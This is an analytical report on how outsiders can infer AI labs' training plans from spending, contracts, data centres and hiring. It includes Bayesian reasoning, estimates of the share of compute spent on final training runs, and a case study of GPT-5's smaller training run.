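# Inferring an AI lab's training plans from its spending and hiring

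## The question, the evidence and how to weigh it

The companies that build large AI models, or labs, publish little about what they plan to train next. Outsiders look for hints in a lab's computing contracts, the accounts it files if it wants to sell shares to the public, its data centers, which use a great deal of power, its job advertisements, and the well-known researchers it gains or loses. This evidence is hard to interpret because a lab usually has several possible reasons for any one of these actions.

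In July 2026, for example, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced a deal in which Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a young lab that guards its research closely, would increase its computing power about tenfold. SSI may have found a training method worth running at a much larger scale. It may still be looking for one and want room for bigger experiments. Or it may have bought chips because they were available and might not be later.

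### Scaling and researching

In this report, a recipe is a training method whose results a lab can predict well enough to risk a large run on it. The method includes the model's architecture, its data and the order of its training stages. Scaling means putting more computing power and data into a recipe. Research means trying methods whose results at full size nobody can predict yet.

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, SSI's chief executive explained why companies like scaling. Sutskever's example was pre-training, the long opening stage in which a model learns to predict text. Once people knew that more data and more computing in a larger network would give a better model, he said, they had "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". Having researchers look for new ideas offers no such assurance.

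How predictable is predictable enough? Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give a version of the test that one can measure. Their subject is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and learns from the scores. They fit a curve to the early part of a run and see whether the rest of the run lands on it:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

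Here C is the computing spent so far, and R(C) is the share of unseen test problems the model then solves. R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that share approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half the gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. On a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour. The run then followed the prediction closely up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Changing the numerical precision at the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. They also found that methods that look better on small budgets can turn out worse on large ones, so a lab without this kind of forecast has to pay for the large run to find out how a method will perform.

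Most labs scale up known methods and research new ones at the same time, because they need a model to sell soon and also want a better method for the model after it. Even a single model can mix the two. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI, which leads the project, publishes its data, code and training logs. The team kept largely the same pre-training settings as for the previous model, Olmo 2, but was still partly working out its method for post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. It ran each post-training stage several times because the theory there is less developed, particularly for RL.

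The sensible question to ask about a lab is what proportion of its effort goes into scaling, and when that proportion shifts. Shifts are hard to date because computing has a lead time, the delay between ordering it and being able to use it. A contract signed today reflects what the lab expects to need when the chips arrive, and its researchers may not yet have the method they plan to run on them.

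People also disagree about how much computing power research needs. Sutskever pointed out to Patel that AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it at larger and larger sizes, and Sutskever agreed. When Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spends five or six billion dollars a year on experiments, Sutskever answered that such labs split their computing among many products and lines of work.

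If research takes little compute, a lab that is only researching has little use for an enormous cluster, so a huge order suggests scaling. If research takes a lot of compute, the order fits a lab that is only researching nearly as well. The study by Khatri and colleagues took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips could in principle get through in about four hours. But most of that work concerned an 8-billion-parameter model, and repeating it on a model a hundred times larger would take far more compute. The amount needed probably varies from idea to idea, which makes it hard to estimate for an outsider who can't see the ideas.

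### How a lab makes a model

Work starts with small experiments. A researcher who wants to know which mixture of code, web pages and textbooks is best for training doesn't have enough computing power to try every mixture on a full-size model, so they train many tiny ones. For *LinMix* (2026), researchers trained about 7,000 such models of 30 to 100 million parameters. Each took 0.2 to 2.6 GPU-hours, and together they took roughly 6,600. A small team with enough chips can do this in very little time.

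Trial runs at growing scale come next, since a result from tiny models may not hold for larger ones. In the *LinMix* project, ten runs of a 4-billion-parameter model took about 17,000 GPU-hours, half of what its reported experiments used. The whole project used about 51,000, a third of it on work outside the reported experiments, such as preliminary work and failed jobs. At the largest labs this phase can take a long time. GPT-4.5 took OpenAI about two years, including planning and runs meant only to remove risk from the main one, according to Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. That source is a machine-made summary of an OpenAI podcast, so the detail deserves some caution.

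Pre-training is one long run on as many chips as the lab can connect. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 47 days for their 32-billion-parameter model, most of it on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. That includes two short final stages, one on higher-quality data and one on long documents. It also includes crashes and restarts, so this step needs engineers who can keep a cluster running. Pre-training *EngGPT2* (2026), a cheaper model, took 23 days on up to 512 older A100 chips and used 235,000 of the project's roughly 250,000 GPU-hours.

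Developers do post-training in stages. They train the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then with RL, and they stop to evaluate it after each stage. The Olmo team spent about nine days on post-training, and at one point trained four copies of the model side by side to compare four learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters). Post-training for *EngGPT2* took about ten days but under 2% of the GPU-hours, with the chips running at well below a tenth of their peak rate. An outsider who sees only the GPU-hours or only the calendar time can therefore badly misjudge the other.

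Post-training is no longer a small part of training at the leading labs. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, at 3.75% of its pre-training compute, but they also note that RL compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3. Sutskever repeated to Patel a rumor on Twitter that labs now spend more on RL than on pre-training. The rumor is unconfirmed, though Sutskever knows the people involved. He had also heard that all the companies have teams that only produce RL environments, the practice tasks on which a model trains. Such staff are one thing an outsider can look for.

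The last step is inference, running the finished model for customers or the lab's own staff. The number of chips it needs depends on how many people use the model and for how long, and the need continues for as long as the model stays in service. A lab that sells a product built on the model also needs many engineers and salespeople to support it, as Sutskever told Patel, in addition to the people who trained the model.

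This report distinguishes a lab's final training run from its R&D compute. The final training run is the run or set of runs that produces the released model, including both pre-training and post-training. R&D compute is all the computing a lab uses to develop models, including the final run, experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. The Olmo team's bill of $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips at two dollars per chip-hour, is almost entirely for the final run. Ettinger and colleagues had already worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and they state that the 56 days leave out any substantial new research ideas. The $2.75 million therefore understates the cost of developing Olmo 3 by an unknown amount.

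Regulators can make a similar error. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that people who discuss computing thresholds often have the final run in mind, so a rule based on that run can miss most of what a lab does with its chips. They add that if most of the money goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could copy the result for a fraction of the cost. The distinction also matters to forecasters, because a lab that is scaling a known recipe should improve along a curve that outsiders can roughly extend, whereas a lab still looking for one may show nothing for two years and then improve suddenly. A new method can also break a trend in the size of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning techniques of late 2024 let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold and keep the same performance.

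### What outsiders can see

| Trace | What it measures directly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computing contract | Money or capacity a lab has committed to, and from what date | Which work will fill the chips |
| Company accounts | Past spending, in the accountants' categories | How it divides between experiments and final runs |
| Buildings and power | Capacity at a site, and when it starts up | Who uses the site, and for what |
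| Job posting | A role the lab wants to fill | How many people it hires, if any |
| Senior researcher's move | One person's choice of employer | Whether money, doubt or a better idea lay behind it |
| Executive's statement | What the lab wants outsiders to think | Whether it is so |

Contracts show at most that a lab wanted to be sure of having the chips, although the money at stake makes them look like the strongest of the six kinds of evidence. This is true even of take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Financial accounts are more precise, but they arrive late and use the filing company's own categories. For example, the R&D compute figure that Denain and Wu took from the share prospectus of Z.ai, a Chinese lab, covers fees to outside providers but excludes the hardware Z.ai owns.

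Buildings are harder to hide, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database explains how to estimate their computing capacity from satellite pictures and permits. Its analysts count the cooling units on a site and the fans on each unit, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to work out how much power the chips draw and how many there are. They state the result in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the site's performance. They reckon an estimate of power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But they once confused two kinds of cooling equipment and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was far too much. The database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concedes that even with a perfect analysis of a building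 it sometimes does not know who uses it, which is a serious gap when the question is whether a lab is scaling or researching.

Job postings are slightly more direct evidence of the kind of work a lab plans to do. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted 21 open roles at OpenAI for designing its own chips and none at Anthropic, which had no such project. But they warn that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one listing may lead to ten hires or none.

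Senior moves are few, and it is easy to make up a story about each one. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Daniel Gross co-founded SSI with Sutskever and Daniel Levy in June 2024. Gross left for Meta a year later. He may have lost faith in SSI's research, or Meta may have made him a very good offer.

### Likelihood ratios and competing hypotheses

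A signal helps decide between two explanations if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the explanations after seeing the signal equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged. A signal is diagnostic if its ratio is far from one in either direction.

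Richards Heuer (1999) reached much the same conclusion with almost no algebra in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that grew out of articles for CIA analysts. In the procedure from his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the analyst lists every reasonable explanation before settling on a favourite, then draws a grid with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works along each row, asking how well that item fits each explanation, and strikes out the items that fit them all. The analyst then works down the columns, looking for evidence against each explanation, and prefers the one with the least against it.

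Heuer gives the example of a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is. Somewhat similarly, a large computing order confirms that a lab has money and ambitions, which was already clear, but is poor evidence of which training plans it has. Heuer is also wary of public statements. In his invented example about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing, Saddam Hussein's declaration has no value as evidence because he might have made it whether or not he planned to retaliate.

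Plus signs in two columns of the grid can hide that an item is twice as probable under one explanation as under the other. To address this, Heuer suggests that analysts write probabilities in the cells. Dividing one cell by another in the same row then gives the likelihood ratio.

He also asks analysts to consider what evidence is missing, and whether they could expect to see it if the explanation were true. Finding no sign of a giant training run is weak evidence against one, because the best public database covers about half of the world's AI computing.

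The analyst can still reach a wrong answer, as Heuer admits, because the judgements that go into the grid are fallible. Dhami (2019) describes the technique as a remedy for confirmation bias, the habit of seeking support for what one already believes, but found only mixed evidence that it reduces the bias when intelligence analysts use it. It is useful here mostly because it makes the analyst write down the rival explanations.

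Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider starts with a 50% probability that a lab is ready to scale. The lab then signs a large computing contract, which the outsider thinks a ready lab would do with probability 0.8 and an unready one with probability 0.4. The ratio is 2, so the odds that the lab is ready rise from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Next the lab advertises for salespeople. Any lab with a product might do that, so the outsider assigns a probability of 0.7 in both cases. The ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same however many such advertisements appear.

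The result depends most on the 0.4, which is also the least certain number. Labs that are not ready may still sign, either to secure computing capacity or to keep it from rivals. If a shortage of chips raises the 0.4 to 0.7, the ratio falls to about 1.14 and the probability to 53%, so the same contract is nearly worthless as evidence even though nothing about the lab has changed.

Another mistake is to count one event twice by treating a contract and a statement made in its announcement as separate signals. NVIDIA's announcement of its deal with SSI, for example, also quoted Sutskever as saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chief executives say something like this in nine out of ten such announcements, whatever the state of their research, and never without one. The probability of the statement alone is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72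 if the lab is ready and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if it is not, a ratio of 2. Multiplying that by the contract's ratio of 2 counts the deal twice and gives odds of four to one, or 80%.

The result is wrong because an outsider who already knows about the contract should expect the statement with probability 0.9 in either case. Given the contract, the statement's likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds should stay at two to one. Multiplying ratios is safe only when each one accounts for the signals already counted.

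Pieces of evidence that share a source can still support each other if an error in one would not cause an error in the others. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power capacity of Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas that serves OpenAI, and they ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. All six concern the same site, but a miscount of fans would not cause an error in a company's own figure for its power, so their rough agreement is some evidence that they are about right. Evidence about a lab's plans would be more closely comparable if the lab signed a contract and, some months later, posted a run of jobs for reinforcement learning engineers that the contract alone gave it little reason to post.

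## What company accounts show about experiments and final training runs

A lab's accounts can show how much it spent on computing, but not how much of that went to final training runs rather than other model development. In March 2026, Denain and Wu estimated that share for OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They compared each company's spending on R&D compute with a separate estimate of what the final runs of its released models cost. Final runs accounted for less than a quarter of the spending at each company.

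| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Models counted | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | Released April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Released in 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Released October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

### Where the totals come from

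The OpenAI figure rests on press reports. Journalists at The Information and The New York Times saw numbers that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. These were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, which OpenAI was charging to its accounts in instalments over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two yearly instalments, which makes the full outlay on research compute $2 billion. It added this to the $3 billion because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. If there were three instalments, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8%. If OpenAI charged the full outlay in one year, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%. The numbers for the last quarter of 2024 were still projections when OpenAI showed them to investors.

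MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish prospectuses before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their totals should be more reliable. But the periods don't quite match. MiniMax's draft prospectus reports spending on cloud computing for training of $140.6 million in 2024 and $142.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, so the $141 million in the table appears to cover calendar 2024. Adding the $37.5 million spent in the last quarter of 2024 to the 2025 figure gives about $180 million for the twelve months to September 2025.

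Denain and Wu quoted a total of $141 million, but they may have calculated the share for final runs from the correct total of $180 million. They estimated that one MiniMax video model cost $18 million and used about 40% of the company's training compute for 2025, which implies roughly $45 million for all of MiniMax's final runs. The reported share of 22.6% would be $41 million if the total were $180 million, which is closer to that figure than the $32 million it would be if the total were $141 million. If they did divide by $141 million, the corrected share is about 18%.

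Z.ai's total of $216 million for the year to June 2025 has a similar problem. Epoch AI elsewhere puts the company's R&D compute spending at $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone. That would leave $33 million for the previous half-year, so spending would have had to rise more than fivefold in six months. Perhaps this total, too, is for calendar 2024. A larger total for the year to June 2025 would either lower the share spent on final runs or leave it unchanged.

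The Z.ai figure also leaves out computing hardware that the company owned or leased. Z.ai's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, describes a change in how the company got its computing. In 2024 it mainly leased equipment, which it counted as capital expenditure, and that expenditure was 462 million yuan (about $64 million). In 2025 it mostly bought computing as a service, and capital expenditure fell to 75 million yuan. Some of the rise in its computing fees may therefore reflect the switch from leasing to services rather than more computing.

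Companies usually book R&D and inference under different headings, so the two are easier to tell apart in their accounts. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $38 million on inference, about a quarter of what it spent on training. Z.ai spent only $9 million on inference in the first half of that year, by Epoch AI's count, but most of its revenue comes from models that run on customers' own machines. OpenAI used most of its computing for R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. An outsider can learn from such figures that a lab is serving more customers, but not how it divides R&D between experiments and final runs.

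### How to price a final run

None of the three companies published the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the number of arithmetic operations that went into training each model:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform each second, utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu assumed that the two Chinese companies used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations per second. The H800 has slower memory and slower links between chips than the H100, so they assumed a lower utilisation than Epoch AI normally does.

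A training run of 3×10^24 operations would take about 3.4 million chip-hours and cost about $7.6 million at $2.25 per chip-hour. This assumes that each chip runs at 25% utilisation and so performs 9.89×10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600, or about 8.9×10^17, operations an hour.

The 25% and the $2.25 are the midpoints of the ranges Denain and Wu used, which ran from 15% to 35% for utilisation in pre-training and from $1.50 to $3 for the price. The same run costs $3.6 million with the most favourable pair of values and nearly $17 million with the least favourable. To combine these uncertainties, they drew values at random 50,000 times and recorded the spread of results. In each draw they used one price and one set of utilisation rates for all the models, on the grounds that these depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors therefore don't cancel out in a total for several models, because an assumed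 price that is too low makes every run look too cheap.

The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. The model spends much of its time generating attempts at problems, which uses the chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, and it isn't clear which range produced the published shares. The geometric midpoint of the lower range is about a third of that of the higher one, so using the lower range would make the same reinforcement learning cost about three times as much. For a model that used a tenth of its operations on reinforcement learning, the cost of the whole run would rise by more than 40%.

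GPT-4.5 was the most expensive of the OpenAI models counted. Epoch AI had better evidence about its training cluster than about the number of operations, so it estimated the cost by multiplying 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and by $1.50 to $3 an hour. The low values give $130 million, the high values give $1.2 billion, and the geometric means of the ranges give about $390 million. Most of the roughly $500 million that Epoch AI assigns to OpenAI's final runs therefore probably comes from this one model. Even at $1.2 billion, GPT-4.5 would have accounted for only about a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending for the year.

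### Timing and utilisation

A lab pays for a model's training some months before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period to the models released in a period that starts and ends one quarter later. This seems reasonable for a final run of about three months. But experiments can come much earlier, which lowers the estimated share of spending that goes to final runs at any fast-growing lab.

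When a lab is growing, final runs can take a smaller share of its yearly spending than of each model's cost, because the lab is already paying for experiments toward a larger model. Suppose a lab spends equally on each model's experiments and final run, does the experiments a year ahead, and doubles its budget every year. In a year when the final run costs $10 million, it also spends $20 million on experiments for the next model, so the final run is a third of that year's spending but half of its model's cost. MiniMax's spending on training compute tripled from $47 million in 2023 to $141 million in 2024, so growth probably explains part of why its final runs took a low share. A low share could even mean that a lab is preparing a much bigger run.

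The shares also measure spending, not computing operations. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs, because jobs fail, researchers stop to find bugs, and chips wait between runs. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, final runs would still account for a minority of each company's operations, at about 18% for OpenAI, 22% for Z.ai and 37% for MiniMax.

Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide. The finding that final runs take a minority still seems reliable, because it would take several errors in the same direction to overturn it. The ranking of the three companies is much less certain.

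### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu used the ranking to test whether imitation lets followers devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final runs. A leading lab has many plausible directions to explore and has to run experiments to find out which ones work at scale. A follower may be able to skip many of these experiments by reading the leader's publications, hearing rumours, training on the leader's outputs, studying how the leader's model behaves, or sometimes just knowing that something is possible.

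MiniMax fits the prediction, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models is separate evidence that it learned from a leader. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's even though it is also well behind the frontier in spending. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often gives its name as Claude, which might mean that Z.ai trained it on Claude's outputs. Denain and Wu put little weight on this, since a model could pick up the same habit from AI-written text on the web.

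MiniMax's fit depends heavily on its video models. The company disclosed too little about the largest, Hailuo 02, to estimate its training cost precisely, and Denain and Wu's 90% range runs from $5 million to $51 million. They defend their middle value of $18 million partly by noting that Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, but revenue is a fairly loose guide to training cost. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%, and the difference from the other two companies nearly disappears.

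However, taking Hailuo out makes MiniMax's share too low, because the money MiniMax spent on video experiments stays in the total. The comparison is also uneven, because OpenAI's share still includes its own video model, Sora Turbo. Epoch AI estimates that Sora Turbo took between 10^24 and 10^26 operations to train. At the utilisation and price in the worked example, that would cost between $2.5 million and $250 million, and the upper figure alone would account for five percentage points of OpenAI's share.

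Imitation may not raise the final run's share of spending, because training on a stronger model's outputs can make that run cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests, on admittedly patchy evidence, that this method can cut the computing needed several-fold. A follower that cut spending on experiments and final runs by the same proportion would show the same share as the leader, so Z.ai's 12.3% is only weak evidence against imitation.

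The same essay argues that followers still need to run experiments when they copy other labs' methods. Some copying is quick. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. But a lab that borrows a method still has to find out how to make it work, and testing whether a method scales takes a lot of computing. This is plausible, but the essay's evidence that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend mostly on experiments is the pair of estimates that Denain and Wu had already made, so the essay doesn't independently confirm those estimates.

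### Why experiments are not the same as research

If final runs take 10% to 23% of R&D compute, the other 77% to 90% includes trial runs, synthetic data and models that the lab never releases, as well as the search for new methods. Epoch AI deliberately left OpenAI's trial runs, which it calls "derisking runs", out of the cost of the final runs.

A lab that already trusts its recipe still needs trial runs to check that the recipe works at the next size up, choose settings such as the learning rate, and find faults in the cluster before they ruin an expensive run. These estimates also count the computing used to produce synthetic data as separate from the final run, although the data is arguably an ingredient of that run. So a lab that is mainly scaling a known recipe and a lab that is mainly searching for a better one could both show a final-run share of 15%, and the likelihood ratio of that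 figure is probably close to one.

The companies' own spending categories do little to separate experiments from final training runs. OpenAI reportedly classed $3 billion of its 2024 spending as training, about six times Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's final runs, so most of that money must have gone to other work. MiniMax reports model training, experiments with architectures, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes in a single line item.

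MiniMax described its business as moving from "research-intensive development to scaled commercial deployment", citing a fall in training compute from 461% of revenue in 2024 to 266% in the first nine months of 2025. The percentage fell because revenue nearly tripled, while spending on training compute rose 38% from the same months of 2024. This could have happened whether MiniMax was scaling a known recipe or still looking for one, so the fall doesn't show which it was doing.

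### What a bigger budget implies

A lab that spends $1 billion on R&D compute, $100 million of it on final runs, could double its spending on final runs by adding 10% to the budget, an increase that an outsider might not notice. It could also double the whole budget and spend all the new money on experiments. A large or growing R&D budget is therefore weak evidence of a large run to come. OpenAI's total spending rose around the time of GPT-5 while its final run shrank. The $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training in 2025 is just as ambiguous.

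More recent accounts have the same limitation. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows R&D expenses of $297 million, up from $124 million a year earlier, mainly because of training compute. MiniMax released its M3 model in that half-year and a video model, H3, soon afterwards. The extra money could have gone to larger final runs, more experiments for each model, or work on unreleased models. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) reports that Z.ai's R&D spending rose by 36.6% over the same period, to 2.1 billion yuan. The slower growth in spending doesn't show that Z.ai's runs grew more slowly than MiniMax's.

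A lab's budget sets an upper limit on what it could have spent on a final training run. At the middle estimate, GPT-4.5's final run cost more than twice as much as all of MiniMax's R&D compute for the year to September 2025, so an outsider could be fairly sure that MiniMax had not secretly paid for a run of that size. For the largest labs, the limit is so high that it rules out very little.

### What the law makes developers disclose

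IAS 38, the international accounting standard on intangible assets, makes a distinction similar to the one between searching and scaling. A company must record research as an expense in the year it occurs, but must record development as an asset once it can show, among other things, that it is technically feasible to finish the product and that the product will probably bring in money. A lab that recorded its final runs as assets would therefore be indicating that it expected its training recipe to work.

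Neither Chinese company seems to do this on any scale. MiniMax records training, fine-tuning and experiments all as R&D expenses. Knowledge Atlas Technology had only 51 million yuan of intangible assets at the end of 2025, compared with 3.18 billion yuan of R&D expenses that year. The standard requires a company to disclose its total R&D expense, but not how much of it was spent on experiments. Denain and Wu hope for more data when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public. American accounting rules also require only the total, so any finer breakdown will be voluntary.

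Companies listed in Hong Kong also report their capital commitments and plans for large investments. These entries may stay empty even when a company is preparing a much larger training run, because it can rent the computing instead of buying buildings or machines. Z.ai reported no capital commitments at the end of 2025. MiniMax reported no significant ones in June 2026, even though its R&D expenses had more than doubled.

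The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers planned training runs as well as completed ones. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which would cost about $25 million at the utilisation and price in the worked example. The count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so it is closer to the compute for the final run than to total R&D compute. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that the model will meet it. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they have to allocate computing in advance.

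The Commission may therefore hear of a large run before it is finished. Outsiders probably won't, because the Act doesn't require anyone to publish the notices. The Commission must publish a list of models that pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but the Act sets no deadline for adding a model that is still in training.

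## OpenAI's GPT-5: total spending rose while the final training run shrank

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Earlier generations of GPT had each used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the previous one. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI expected its spending on R&D compute to nearly double that year. Someone who followed only the spending would have expected a larger final training run.

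GPT-4.5 came out of a very large pre-training run, which Epoch AI thinks probably lasted from May to September 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which relays reporting by The Information, OpenAI developed the model under the name Orion to succeed GPT-4o, its main model at the time, but the gains were disappointingly small, so it used the name GPT-4.5 instead. The model was also slower and more expensive than GPT-4o. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

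### Why the final run shrank

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) doesn't give a figure for GPT-5's run. The argument is indirect and depends on how post-training had changed.

Until about September 2024, most language models used around a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Developers then found ways to train models to reason at length, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and far cheaper, because post-training was only about 1% of the total. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a lab that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same overall performance by spending $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold cut in pre-training is based on limited data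 and varies with the benchmark, so these numbers are a poor guide to what GPT-5 cost.

The saving explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. Applying the new post-training to GPT-4.5 itself would have produced a better model still, but Epoch AI says the methods weren't ready for a model of that size. A larger model needs more time and computing power for each practice problem in reinforcement learning. The lab also has to retest its methods on the larger model and collect practice tasks and data, which take a long time to design.

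OpenAI had little time, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model would also be cheaper to serve. Epoch AI is unsure how much the serving cost mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later described a change of approach that fits this account. In an April 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that OpenAI used to concentrate on raw pre-training capability, but over the previous two years had given more weight to how easily it could run the resulting model, partly because reinforcement learning requires running it so much. He didn't say how large GPT-5 was.

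If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI had a post-training recipe it trusted for a smaller model but was still looking for one that would work at the size of GPT-4.5. So it scaled up post-training on the smaller model as far as time allowed and paid for experiments to find a recipe for the larger one.

### What the budget would have predicted

The Information's projections put OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $9 billion in 2025, compared with about $5 billion in 2024. Assuming four yearly instalments of research compute instead of two would raise the 2024 figure only to $7 billion.

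An outsider who knew that final runs took 9.6% of the 2024 total, and assumed that the share would stay the same, would have predicted a rise in spending on final runs from about $480 million to about $860 million. They would probably have expected most of that to go to GPT-5, as the flagship. The history of the GPT series also suggested a larger run. Another hundredfold increase in compute from GPT-4 would have meant about 10^27 operations.

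These two predictions don't independently support each other, because both assume that OpenAI would use more computing to do a bigger version of what it had done before. Both failed once post-training became a cheaper way to improve its models.

Counting chips would have helped a little. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 operations would have used about half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for its customers, who by one estimate took 44% of its computing. An outsider with these figures could have ruled out the hundredfold step, but not a run somewhat larger than GPT-4.5, which had probably needed no more than 100,000 H100s. OpenAI had enough chips to repeat GPT-4.5 and chose not to, so a shortage of chips explains at most part of the decision.

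Much of the extra money presumably went to experiments. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run took less. Some of the spending may have had little to do with GPT-5. Brockman told Kantrowitz in April 2026 that a forthcoming model, code-named Spud, had a newly pre-trained base containing "maybe two years worth of research". If so, OpenAI was paying for pre-training research throughout 2025, even though its latest release made it look as if the company had lost interest in pre-training.

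### Had pre-training stalled?

Many people instead concluded from the smaller run that larger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile. The best evidence for this view came from The Information's sources. According to The Decoder, they said that OpenAI's changes to pre-training had worked on smaller models but not on larger ones, and that OpenAI was running out of high-quality web data. As late as June 2025, none of the models in development was good enough to be called GPT-5. On launch day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, acknowledged in *GPT-5 hot take* that there was good progress on many fronts, but said it was not the huge leap people had expected. He suggested that "perhaps scaling is not in fact all you need".

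Transformer quotes two former OpenAI researchers who disagreed. Bob McGrew, once the company's chief research officer, wrote that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". Log-linear returns mean that each tenfold increase in compute brings a gain of about the same size. Gains from reasoning were still larger than that, so a lab would spend money there first. Rohan Pandey replied that nobody had yet built the data centres for a run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute, so it was too early to say how such a run would turn out.

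The small size of GPT-5's run couldn't settle this, because both sides would have expected it. The report that changes failed to carry over to larger models is more informative, but it is evidence of trouble with a particular recipe. Khatri and colleagues had the same trouble with some reinforcement learning methods but not with others. A lab whose changes fail to carry over has good reason to spend heavily on experiments before it tries another large run. The two sides really differed over what OpenAI would do next.

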